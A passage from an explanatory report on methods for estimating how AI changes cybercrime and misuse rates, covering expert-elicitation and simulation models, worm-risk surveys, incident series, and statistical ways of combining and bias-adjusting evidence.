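Estimated damage fell with 2025-level AI in two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanations suggest that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This could happen, but a capable intelligence service would presumably stop using a tool that made its work worse, and according to the same explanations, such a service could limit the problem. Small reductions also compound when a model multiplies its factors. If AI lowers each of four factors by 5%, the total falls by 19%.

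The other reason is statistical. For quantities such as damage per attack, the researchers fit a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI, an attack would most likely do $1 million of damage but could do between $0.1 million and $20 million. The mean is about $4 million. Claude then estimates that with AI, the most likely damage is $1.2 million, with a range of only $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The mean in the model falls 70% to $1.2 million, even though Claude's estimate of the most likely damage went up.

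Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline in these scenarios, so at least part of the fall is probably an artefact of those ranges. The same problem lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed the reductions. Some of the seven increases may therefore be too small. Asking Claude for the ratio between the two worlds would avoid the problem, because it would no longer have to reproduce the baseline's range.

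### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray and colleagues could compare Claude with human experts only in the small-company ransomware scenario. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Adding AI to the attack raised the experts' estimates of total risk much more than it raised Claude's, in some comparisons over ten times as much.

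The nine people also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. One likely reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, whereas AI could multiply the number of attackers by any amount. Their disagreement about quantities is a serious problem for estimating misuse rates, because trials can't measure the number of attackers either.

Some of the human answers look careless. One expert estimated a factor with AI at only a third of its baseline value, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes estimating less uplift from an AI that could solve harder tasks. Its five characters agreed with each other more than the people did, perhaps only because one model was playing all of them.

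The 6% figure overstates the agreement on probabilities. Suppose the baseline for a step is 50%, the human experts estimate 56% with AI, and Claude estimates 53%. Claude's estimate is about 5% lower, but it implies half as much uplift. Small differences also compound over a long attack. If Claude's estimates are 5% lower at each of ten steps, its estimate of the chance of completing the attack is about 40% lower.

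Even perfect agreement between the experts and Claude would not show that their estimates were accurate. Both saw the same baselines, which probably made their answers more similar, and Claude learned much of what it knows from text by people like these experts. Experts can also be wrong as a group, as the virologists were when they forecast the results of the laboratory trial. A better test would be to have both people and Claude predict the results of hacking trials before they are published.

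### A simpler model of computer worms

Other researchers use far fewer factors. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study programs that spread by themselves between computers, focusing on those that destroy or lock data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

For each of five classes of attacker, they estimate the chance that the class is able to launch such a worm and the chance that at least one member would want to. Multiplying these gives p, the chance of an attack from that class within a year. The chance of an attack from any class is:

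1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

If p is 10% for one class, 20% for another and zero for the rest, the chance is 28%. An attack that would do $10 billion of damage then adds $2.8 billion to the year's expected losses.

The scenario with AI assumes that a study finds that an AI model enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build the powerful attack tools these worms need, given three months of full-time work. It also assumes that the model's weights are public and that it has no safeguards. Under those conditions, the first major worm attack would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion to expected annual damage.

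Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about the total risk directly, in case the model itself was wrong.

| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the AI ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
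| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Only 21 people took part in the first round, 8 of them experts, and 4 experts answered the second. All of them responded before April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking skills. The median expert expected AI to reach the ability in question in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

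The model estimates the chance of a first major attack, so it doesn't give a full misuse rate. It includes the number of attackers in its willingness factor, since a larger group is more likely to contain someone who wants to attack. Halstead and Righetti write that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better. A separate factor would have made it easier to see whether AI was drawing in new people.

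They defend using few factors by arguing that simple models usually predict at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. Each extra factor requires another choice by the researcher and adds an error that may be correlated with the others. Murray and colleagues accept that dividing an attack into narrow steps can miss routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have considered. But a detailed model shows which step AI helps with most, and therefore where to put defences. For estimating the yearly total, the simpler model seems safer.

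### Simulating people who respond to each other

Both groups' models treat defenders as fixed. In an agent-based simulation, each attacker, target and defender follows its own rules and responds to what the others have just done.

Suppose recipients of phishing emails become warier when many people around them have fallen for one:

share who click = 4% / (1 + last week's victims / 2,000)

If criminals send 100,000 emails a week, the click rate settles at 2%, or 2,000 victims a week. AI then lets the criminals send 200,000. The number of victims jumps to 4,000 in the first week, drops to about 2,700 in the second, rises to 3,400 in the third and eventually settles near 3,100. The lasting increase is about 1.6-fold, compared with the doubling that would have occurred if the click rate had stayed at 2%.

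More rules could make filters improve after each wave of attacks, or make criminals give up as each email earns them less. Because every rule is an assumption, the simulation still needs measurements of how real people respond. For example, if people's wariness grows less than it does under this formula, the increase will be closer to twofold.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers now simulate people with language models instead of hand-written rules. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested whether these agents reproduce the results of 15 well-known studies of how people think and behave when their security or privacy is at stake. On a scale from 0 to 100, twelve models averaged between 50 and 64, and newer and larger models did not reliably do better. Some agents scored above 95 on particular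 behaviour tests when told to reason imperfectly and weigh privacy against benefits, as people do.

Those high scores may not mean that the agents closely match human behaviour. For the behaviour tests, the paper's formula compares how often agents do something under two conditions, such as revealing personal information on a casual or a formal web page. Agents that behave identically in both conditions score 50. A score above 95 requires at least a 63-fold difference, however small the difference was among real people. An agent could therefore get a high score by exaggerating a human tendency. Most of the behaviour tests concern privacy, and none measures whether people click on phishing emails.

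Realistic simulated individuals don't guarantee a realistic group. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, had agents exchange emails and compared the results with real email archives, including one of 149 people from the energy company Enron. The agents wrote plausible messages, but over time they stopped initiating conversations and email traffic died away. They were also worse than a randomly rewired network at reproducing how often people wrote back to those who emailed them.

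Miao and colleagues kept the conversation going by having about 10% of the agents send messages from the real archive, but the other agents then wrote too much. A statistical model of when people send email, fitted to the earlier data, largely corrected this, reducing the error in the ratio of weekend to weekday activity from 0.55 to 0.05.

Faults like these would distort a simulation of fraud. A scam would stop spreading too early in a network where agents stop sending messages, and it would get too many replies from agents that answer everything. The repairs need real messages and timings, which researchers have for office email but rarely for criminal groups. Inserting real messages also supplies part of the result the simulation is supposed to produce. Neither study tested whether agents behave like offenders, whose decisions matter most for a misuse rate.

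### Checks a simulation should pass

A simulation should first be able to reproduce past rates from past conditions, allowing for unrecorded crime. This check exposed a problem in the worm survey. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have each done at least $1 billion of damage. That implies roughly a 13% chance of such a worm per year and average losses of about $1 billion a year. The survey's median estimates of losses in a year without further AI progress were $10 billion and $15 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider these implausible and give more weight to their other estimates, which fit the past better.

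Very small probabilities of enormous losses probably explain much of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. If the damage were $3 trillion, that chance alone would add $3 billion to the expected losses. Few people can tell by intuition whether such a probability should be 0.1% or 0.01%, but the difference changes the expected losses by billions of dollars.

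Some scenarios have no past rate for a simulation to reproduce. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a July 2026 report on catastrophic cyberattacks against the American power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Researchers can check parts of a model of such an attack against smaller attacks, but not the model's overall estimate.

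The second check is a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to find out which affect the answer most. Suppose the number of actors is uncertain by a factor of 5 either way, attempts by a factor of 2 and success by a factor of 1.2. If the three are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of 5.8. A trial that removed all uncertainty about success would still leave a factor of about 5.8. Reducing the uncertainty about actors from a factor of 5 to 2.5 would bring it down to 3.2, so in this case a survey of offenders would be more useful than a trial. In SaferAI's models, however, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

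Researchers should vary the model's form as well as its numbers. Halstead and Righetti tried two kinds of probability distribution for capability and willingness, and the median expected damage typically changed by less than 20%. Letting defenders respond could change the result much more, as the phishing example shows.

Finally, a simulation should predict data that its builders haven't seen. Matching past data is weak evidence if they adjusted the inputs until the model fitted. They could instead use data only up to 2024, predict 2025 and compare the prediction with what happened. They could also publish ranges for the coming year. If the nine cyber models each gave a 90% range for next year's damage, about eight of the ranges should contain the real figure. If five or fewer did, the ranges would almost certainly be too narrow, since independent ranges of the right width would do that badly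 less than 1% of the time.

Murray and colleagues write that if a model predicted ten times the damage and consistent yearly figures showed no effect, this would be significant evidence against the model. But the nine models as they stand would be hard to refute this way, because they assume that every attacker has unrestricted AI. If a prediction failed, its defenders could reply that most attackers didn't have it. A testable version would have to state in advance what share of attackers will use AI, how often safeguards will stop them and how much defences will improve.

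## Combining the three kinds of estimate

Medical researchers often use a meta-analysis to average the results of several studies of one treatment, giving more weight to the more precise studies. A regulator could also average the results of a trial, an incident series and a simulation, but only after converting each result into an estimate of the same quantity.

### Converting to one estimand

In one of the first section's examples, AI doubles the number of attempts but cuts the chance of success from 2% to 1.5%, so successful acts rise by half. A perfect trial would find a risk ratio of 0.75, and perfect incident records would show a rate ratio of 1.5. Their average (the square root of their product, since these are ratios) is about 1.06, which a reader would take to mean that AI changes almost nothing. Although both ratios are correct, they shouldn't be averaged, because the first measures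 the change in success per attempt and the second measures the change in successful acts per year.

Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, point out that an average of dissimilar studies applies to a population of studies, not of people. Such an average may be enough to summarise a literature, but a regulator needs a figure for particular offenders and victims.

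Suppose the target is the yearly rate ratio for successful break-ins in one country, comparing AI as offenders actually use it with no AI. A trial finds a risk ratio of 1.6 after reweighting to real offenders. If half of all attempts involve AI, and would otherwise have been as likely to work as the rest, overall success rises 1.3-fold:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.3

If AI also raises the number of actors 1.1-fold and attempts per actor 1.05-fold, the rate ratio is about 1.5:

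1.3 × 1.1 × 1.05 ≈ 1.5

The trial measured neither of those last two factors, so the converted figure needs a wider interval than the trial's own.

Simulation estimates also need converting. SaferAI's models estimate yearly damage and assume that every attacker uses AI, so an analyst would have to divide by the damage per attack to get the number of attacks, then adjust for attackers who don't use AI. If attacks triple when every attacker uses AI, they only double when half use it and the rest carry on as before.

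Incident counts already reflect every factor, but some counts cover attempts instead of successes. To estimate the change in successful attacks from reports of malicious internet addresses, the analyst has to multiply the change in reports by any change in the success rate per attempt and divide by any change in the detection rate.

### A joint model

Instead of converting each result by hand, researchers can build a single model in which each source informs the part it measured. Epidemiologists call this evidence synthesis and use it for diseases whose cases mostly go unseen. Presanis, Pebody and colleagues (2014) used it in *Synthesising evidence to estimate pandemic (2009) A/H1N1 influenza severity in 2009-2011* to estimate what share of swine flu infections in England were fatal. Because nobody could count the infections directly, the researchers multiplied the chance that an infection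 causes symptoms, the chance that someone with symptoms goes to hospital, and the chance that a hospital patient dies. They treated each recorded count as the true number multiplied by a detection probability. Blood tests, hospital records and death reports each informed a different part of the model.

A model of AI misuse could have the same structure:

rate ratio = a × m × s

change in recorded cases = a × m × s × d × c

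| Term | What it measures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| a | Change in the number of actors | Surveys of offenders, expert elicitation |
| m | Change in attempts per actor | Data on blocked attempts, expert elicitation |
| s | Change in success per attempt | Trials, reweighted to offenders |
| d | Change in detection probability | Test accounts, victim surveys |
| c | Effect of everything else that changed | Comparison series |

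The researcher gives each term a prior, which is a range of plausible values with a probability for each, based on everything except the incident counts. The researcher then uses Bayes' rule to shift the probabilities towards combinations of values that fit the counts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this approach for AI risks generally, starting with expert judgement as the prior and updating it with new evaluations.

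The example above used values of 1.1 for actors, 1.05 for attempts and 1.3 for success, which multiply to 1.5. Suppose success is uncertain by about 20% (one standard deviation), and actors and attempts by about 15% each. Detection and other causes probably had no net effect on the count, but that is also uncertain by about 20%. Suppose also that the recorded count turns out to be only 24% above its earlier trend.

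The model lowers the estimated rate ratio from 1.5 to about 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.83. It reduces the estimate for success from 1.3 to 1.22, for actors from 1.1 to 1.06 and for attempts from 1.05 to 1.02. It also estimates that detection and other causes reduced the count by about 6%. The least certain estimates change the most, so the estimate for success falls below the trial's result even though nobody observed any new attempts succeed or fail.

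Researchers can check whether the sources fit together by removing one and seeing what the others imply about it. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) does this for a set of HIV studies and finds two that appear to conflict with the rest. In the example here, the model without the trial would put the change in success at about 1.07:

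1.24 / (1.1 × 1.05) ≈ 1.07

The trial's 1.3 is higher, but the gap is well within the uncertainty of the two figures.

A joint model can also carry evidence forward from year to year. Presanis and colleagues used their results for the first two waves of swine flu as priors for the third, after some of the original data sources had closed or changed. Analysing all three waves at once led to the same main conclusions. The drawback is that joint models are complex. *Analysing Multiple Epidemic Data Sources* (2018) warns that they are difficult to build and criticise, and a regulator may reasonably distrust a result that only its authors can check.

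### Counts cannot reveal their own detection rate

A rise in recorded cases can come from more crime or from better detection, as in the earlier example of police records. If detection had fallen by a fifth, a 24% rise in recorded cases would mean 55% more crime.

Adding more reports to the 464 million in the address series wouldn't separate the true rate from the reporting probability. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) shows that under-reported counts are equally likely under every pair of true rate and reporting probability with the same product.

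Stoner and colleagues say researchers can address this problem either by finding some places or periods where they know the count is complete, or by using outside evidence to set a prior for the reporting rate. They use the second method for tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil. The World Health Organization had estimated that the country's authorities detected between 84% and 91% of cases. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) also calls for at least one informative prior when counts are both late and incomplete.

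The outside evidence is much weaker for cybercrime. If the share of victims who complain rose from 12% to 15%, which is well within the range of the published estimates, complaints would increase by a quarter even if the number of victims stayed the same.

Stoner and colleagues also found that their model alone can't show whether a given influence acts on the cases or on the reporting. ChatGPT's release could have acted on both, by helping criminals and by making companies and victims more alert. If an equation contains only the release date, it gives a single estimate for the whole jump, and the analyst has to decide whether to attribute that to cases or to reporting.

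Direct tests of detection are the best remedy. With 100 test accounts a year, as in the earlier example, the change in detection is still uncertain by about 19% (one standard deviation). With 1,000 accounts and the same catch rates, that would fall to about 6%.

### A weighted average, step by step

If a joint model is too much work, a weighted average of converted results is a reasonable approximation. The example below assumes that all three results are already rate ratios for the same estimand. The trial and simulation figures are invented. The incident figure, the jump in address reports after ChatGPT's release, comes from *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025). Using it assumes that neither detection nor success per attempt changed.

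The calculation uses natural logarithms, because on that scale a doubling and a halving are equally far from no effect. It has four steps.

1. Take the logarithm of each ratio.
2. Find each standard error by subtracting the logarithm of the lower limit from that of the upper limit and dividing by 3.92 (a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide).
3. Give each result a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error.
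4. Average the logarithms using these weights, then convert back to a ratio.

| Source | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Logarithm | Standard error | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8) | 0.405 | 0.320 | 9.8 | 1.8% |
| Incidents | 1.24 (1.14 to 1.35) | 0.215 | 0.043 | 537 | 97.6% |
| Simulation | 2.0 (0.7 to 6) | 0.693 | 0.548 | 3.3 | 0.6% |

average = (9.8 × 0.405 + 537 × 0.215 + 3.3 × 0.693) / 550 ≈ 0.221

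standard error = 1 / √550 ≈ 0.043

Converting back gives a rate ratio of 1.25, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 1.36. This is almost exactly the incident result, and the trial and simulation barely change it. The incident series dominates because its interval is narrow, but that interval reflects only variation in the weekly counts, not the possibility that something other than AI caused the jump.

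A standard random-effects meta-analysis wouldn't fix this. It adds uncertainty when results differ by more than chance would explain. Here the trial and simulation are so imprecise that chance easily explains the differences, so the method adds no uncertainty and returns the same 1.25. It also assumes that we can't predict from a study's design which way its result will differ from the others, but we know that a trial leaves out new offenders.

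### Adding an allowance for bias

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, treat the possible bias in each study as a second source of uncertainty and add its variance to the study's own. Suppose the analysts think the incident result could be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale. That means there are about two chances in three that the bias lies between a factor of 0.82 and a factor of 1.22. The incident weight becomes:

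1 / (0.043² + 0.2²) ≈ 23.9

The other weights stay the same, so the total is about 37:

average = (9.8 × 0.405 + 23.9 × 0.215 + 3.3 × 0.693) / 37 ≈ 0.308

standard error = 1 / √37 ≈ 0.164

The combined rate ratio is now 1.36, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.88. Incidents have 65% of the weight, the trial 26% and the simulation 9%.

| Standard deviation of the bias in the incident result | Incidents' share of weight | Combined rate ratio (95% interval) |
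|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.25 (1.15 to 1.36) |
| 0.1 | 87% | 1.28 (1.05 to 1.57) |
| 0.2 | 65% | 1.36 (0.99 to 1.88) |
| 0.4 | 32% | 1.48 (0.95 to 2.32) |
| Incident result left out | 0% | 1.61 (0.94 to 2.77) |

The lower limit falls below 1 once the allowance exceeds about 0.17. Two analysts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether there is clear evidence that AI raised the rate, only because one chose an allowance of 0.15 and the other chose 0.2.

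The estimate also rises as trust in the incident series falls, even though most of the doubts about that series suggest that it overstates AI's effect. The allowance treats errors in both directions as equally likely, so it only reduces the weight on the incident ratio, which is the lowest of the three. Analysts who think that other causes inflated the jump by about 10% should first divide 1.24 by 1.1. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, the combined ratio is then 1.28, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.77.

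The trial and simulation estimates also need wider margins of error, because proxy tasks differ from real crimes and experts may all be wrong in the same way. With standard deviations of 0.3 for the trial, 0.5 for the simulation, and 0.2 for incidents without the 10% correction, the combined estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.87.

Some analysts reduce the weight of a doubtful source by a fixed proportion. Villner and Bottai describe a scheme that gives randomised trials a quality weight of 1 and registry-based studies 0.5. Halving the weight of the incident series here would still leave it with 95% of the total weight. A related method, the power prior, counts a source as if it contained only a fraction of its data. Counting about 4% of the incident data would give the series the same weight as a bias allowance of 0.2 does. But under the power prior, ten times as many equally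 informative weeks of data would get ten times the weight, whereas the allowance caps the series' weight at 25. The allowance seems better because a longer series doesn't remove a confounder.

### How analysts choose the allowance, and why they disagree

Turner and colleagues start by writing down the target question and a short description of an ideal version of each study, one that its researchers carried out perfectly. Internal bias is the difference between the real study and the ideal version. External bias is the difference between the ideal version and the target question. In a trial of AI assistance, control participants who secretly use AI cause internal bias, while recruiting students to stand in for criminals causes external bias.

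Several assessors then consider each bias separately, asking what effect it alone might make a study appear to find if the true effect were zero. Each assessor marks a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose this fairly narrow range because people judge moderate levels of certainty better than high ones. Half the width of the range on the log scale serves as the standard deviation.

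An allowance of 0.2 for the address series could come from three such judgements, with standard deviations of 0.15 for changes in reporting, 0.1 for other events that autumn and 0.08 for the season:

√(0.15² + 0.1² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.2

This assumes that the three biases are independent. If they all pushed the count in the same direction together, the allowance would be 0.33.

Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight studies, only one of them a randomised trial, of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. The injection prevents an immune reaction that can harm later babies. The combined odds ratio for the reaction was 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46) before adjustment and 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) afterwards. The variance almost tripled, and the largest and most precise study lost the most influence, but the injection still clearly worked. A rate ratio of 1.25 is much closer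 to 1, the value for no effect, so the same adjustment can easily widen the interval around a finding about AI until it includes 1.

The usual objection is that the allowances are opinions. Turner and colleagues reply that analysts make even stronger judgements when they exclude some studies and treat the rest as perfect. For example, the official British review of the injection based its main conclusions on only two of eleven studies. Their reply is good because an allowance of zero is also an opinion, and it is indefensible for the address series.

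But an openly stated judgement can still be wrong, and Villner and Bottai warn that the adjusted result then contains the same mistake. The four assessors in the injection example gave similar odds ratios, from 0.25 to 0.31, but they were the paper's own authors and came from only two disciplines. AI company employees and people who campaign against those companies would probably disagree more about AI misuse.

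Data on past biases can narrow such disagreements. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) combines assessors' opinions with evidence on how much similar flaws have distorted earlier medical trials. No comparable collection of evidence exists for studies of AI misuse, but the placebo dates described earlier could supply some for incident series with a long enough history. If the estimated jumps at dates when nothing important happened have a standard deviation of 0.2, an allowance below 0.2 is hard to justify.

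In *Four key challenges in infectious disease modelling using data from multiple sources*, De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues (2015) advise analysts to specify at least the direction of a bias where they can. Otherwise the bias term may absorb every discrepancy without explaining any. They offer no general rule for weighting evidence and note that results usually depend on the weights chosen. Analysts should therefore publish the combined estimate under several allowances, including those proposed by critics on each side.

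People who can't agree on probabilities may still agree on limits to each study's bias. Villner and Bottai describe a method by the economist Charles Manski that gives each study an interval wide enough to cover its largest plausible bias, then keeps only the values that lie in every interval. Suppose the trial's 1.5 and the incident series' 1.24 could each be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5, and the simulation's 2.0 by a factor of up to 3. The intervals are then 1.0 to 2.25 for the trial, 0.83 to 1.86 for the incident series and 0.67 to 6 for the simulation, and the values common to all three run from 1.0 to 1.86. The method doesn't require anyone to choose weights for the studies, but it gives no best estimate, and its result is only as good as the limits.

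### Counting the same evidence twice

A weighted average also assumes that its inputs are independent. Suppose a simulation takes its figure for success from the trial and its other factors add little, so it too gives 1.5 with an interval from 0.8 to 2.8. Averaging the two as if they were separate studies narrows the interval to 0.96 to 2.34, which makes the evidence look stronger even though the simulation added no new evidence. If the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval would be about 0.87 to 2.58.

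The conversion at the start of this section can cause the same problem less visibly. It multiplied the trial's result by estimates for actors and attempts. If those estimates came from the same experts who supplied the simulation's inputs, an error in their view of how many people AI draws into crime would affect both the converted result and the simulation's result.

SaferAI's models show how hard it can be to separate the sources. Errors in the incident data used for the baselines largely cancel out of a rate ratio. The estimates of AI's effect are a bigger concern because, according to their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues gave experts base rates, incident reports and similar past cases before asking for estimates. An expert who had just read that attacks rose after ChatGPT's release might give a higher number for that reason, and averaging it with the incident series would count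 the rise twice. Murray and colleagues also suggest adding trials and incident data to future versions, which would improve the simulations but make them less independent of those sources.

Two sources can also count the same people. De Angelis and colleagues report that during the swine flu pandemic, patients in Britain could contact their doctor, a national phone and internet service, or both, and nobody knew how many had done both. The service was set up to take pressure off doctors, so people who used one were probably less likely to use the other. Researchers who used both sources assumed they were independent because they had no data on the overlap. The same problem arises when fraud victims can complain to a bank, the police or both.

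Analysts can avoid most double counting by listing the original data behind every number and using each dataset once. Turner and colleagues found that three of their eleven studies shared one control group, so they kept one and dropped the other two. The eight-week laboratory trial, the summary of it and the later review of its participants' conversations all concern the same 153 people and should count as one study. In a joint model, the trial should inform the success term, and the simulation should contribute only the terms that came from other evidence. If analysts can't separate those terms, it is safer to leave the simulation out of the average and report its result alongside. In future, researchers could ask experts for their estimates before a trial's results appear and record the date.

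## Judging the evidence when events are rare or the methods disagree

A combined estimate can hide a disagreement between its sources, and some harms have no recorded events to combine. Regulators and companies still have to make decisions in both situations.

### Comparing methods with different biases

In triangulation, epidemiologists compare results from methods whose main biases have different causes. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets minimum conditions for this. The methods must address the same causal question, and researchers must allow for differences in how long people had the exposure. Researchers should also name each method's main biases and, where possible, say whether each would make the effect look larger or smaller. Ideally, some biases run in opposite directions. If the methods then agree, bias is an unlikely explanation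 for the result.

Researchers should write down the direction of bias they expect from each method before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to think of a bias that explains away an unwelcome result.

In an example from Lawlor and colleagues, three kinds of study all found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease, but the effect was largest in genetic studies, smaller in studies that followed groups of people, and smallest in drug trials. The expected biases could not explain this order, because they would have exaggerated the effect in the drug trials and the follow-up studies. The effects probably differed because the trials covered about 5 years of lower blood pressure, the follow-up studies 13, and the genetic studies a whole life of about 55. Trials of AI assistance last from hours to weeks, while offenders have had years to practise, so a trial could find a smaller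 effect than a study of offenders without either result being wrong.

The table applies the method to AI misuse. The third column gives the likely error in the estimated rate ratio.

| Method | Main bias | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Leaves out new offenders and extra attempts | Too low | Count offenders and blocked attempts |
| Trial | Some controls secretly use AI | Too close to 1 | Browsing logs and exit surveys |
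| Trial | Practice targets have no defenders | Too high | Repeat the task with defenders |
| Incidents | Victims report more, or investigators improve | Too high | Victim surveys and test accounts |
| Incidents | AI makes crimes harder to notice | Too low | Inspect a random sample of networks or accounts |
| Incidents | Something else changed at the same time | Either | A comparison series that AI can't affect |
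| Simulation | Every attacker has AI and defenders don't respond | Too high | Use measured rates of AI use and blocking |
| Simulation | The model omits new routes that AI opens | Too low | Ask outside experts to look for missing routes |
| Simulation | Experts share a mistaken belief | Either | Have them predict unpublished trial results |

A result that goes against its method's expected bias deserves extra weight. Finding almost no increase in misuse is more reassuring from a simulation that assumes every attacker has unrestricted AI than from a trial of beginners.

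*Triangulation in biomedical research* warns that methods may agree because they share a bias, for instance when they all use data that misclassify the outcome. Lawlor and colleagues therefore don't count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation. By that standard, the two models of abuse reports after ChatGPT's release count as one piece of evidence, not two, because a change in reporting would bias both.

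### When a trial finds no effect but incidents rise

Suppose a trial finds that AI doesn't make fraud emails more effective, yet fraud complaints rise to 60% above their earlier trend. There are at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The trial was too small | Its confidence interval includes a 60% rise |
| AI led to more offenders or more attempts | Attempts rise, but success per attempt doesn't |
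| Offenders have better tools or more practice | A repeat with current tools and practised users finds an effect |
| AI helps people unlike the volunteers | The extra frauds come mostly from one type of offender |
| More victims complain | A victim survey rises less than complaints do |
| Something else increased fraud | Frauds that AI can't help with rise just as much |

Several explanations can be partly right. Suppose a survey shows that the number of victims has risen by only 20%. More complaints per victim then account for a factor of 1.33 (1.6 / 1.2). If doorstep fraud, which AI hardly helps with, has risen by 5%, other causes may account for another factor of 1.05. That leaves a factor of 1.14:

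1.6 / (1.33 × 1.05) ≈ 1.14

If email providers also find that fraudsters are sending about 14% more emails, the trial and the complaints no longer conflict, because AI could be increasing the number of attempts without improving any of them. The providers' count wouldn't prove that AI caused the extra emails, but it would show that the number of attempts is the factor to investigate.

### When a trial finds a large effect but incidents stay flat

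The opposite disagreement has a different set of explanations.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few offenders use AI for this task | Seized devices and investigations show little use |
| Safeguards stop them | Offenders meet refusals and move to unrestricted models |
| A later step limits the crime | More attacks begin, but they fail at the same later step |
| Defences have improved as much as attacks | Poorly defended targets suffer more attacks |
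| Offenders switched from another crime | The other crime falls |
| Victims or police notice fewer cases | Surveys or inspections find a rise that police records miss |
| The practice task was too easy | The effect disappears when the task includes defenders |

A large effect can be hard to detect simply because few offenders use AI. If AI triples an attempt's chance of success but offenders use it in only 5% of attempts, total successes rise by 10%, which could be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

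Improved defences are the most worrying explanation, because the flat total may not last. Suppose 1,000 phishing emails used to reach their targets and 2% worked, giving 20 victims. AI raises the success rate to 6%, but new filters let through only 333 emails, so there are still about 20 victims. An organisation without the new filters would have 60. Comparing organisations with and without the filters would reveal the effect, provided they were similar in other ways.

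Hacking in 2026 looks somewhat like this second disagreement. AI agents can complete practice attacks that most people failed a year earlier, yet Hughes and colleagues found little disruption on criminal forums. They attribute this to safeguards and crowded criminal markets. Forum posts can't show how much each contributed, or whether more capable groups are using agents without discussing them.

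Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and the teams that track hackers build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. At present, an AI company may know what a hacker asked its model, while a security firm knows what happened to the victim. If the two could match, for example, 30 of 200 investigated break-ins to misused AI accounts, AI would have had some part in at least 15% of them. Investigators could also see how far other users banned for misuse got.

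Such a database would still miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and it would need to include break-ins done without AI for comparison. Wide access could also let hackers learn how investigators identified them, so the public version would probably have to leave out technical details.

### Zero events and the rule of three

For the worst harms there may be no incidents at all. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate what an empty record rules out. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

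e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of it because some claim to have no complications. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 3%. (For proportions like this one, the approximation needs more than about 30 cases.)

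Suppose nobody has recorded an AI-assisted biological attack in the four years since ChatGPT came out. The upper limit on the attack rate is then 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year. Ruling out a rate above one attack per century would take 300 years without a recorded attack. If investigators would recognise only half of such attacks, the limit after four years doubles to 1.5 a year.

The upper limit isn't a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new medical dye given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But an older dye caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and nobody had reason to expect the new one to be far worse. Taking that into account, Winkler and colleagues estimate a risk of about 0.02%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

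They also show that a deliberately cautious input can lead to understating a risk. The newborn daughter of one of the three had tested positive for a rare disorder, in a screening programme with about 13,000 correct negative results and no known false positives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

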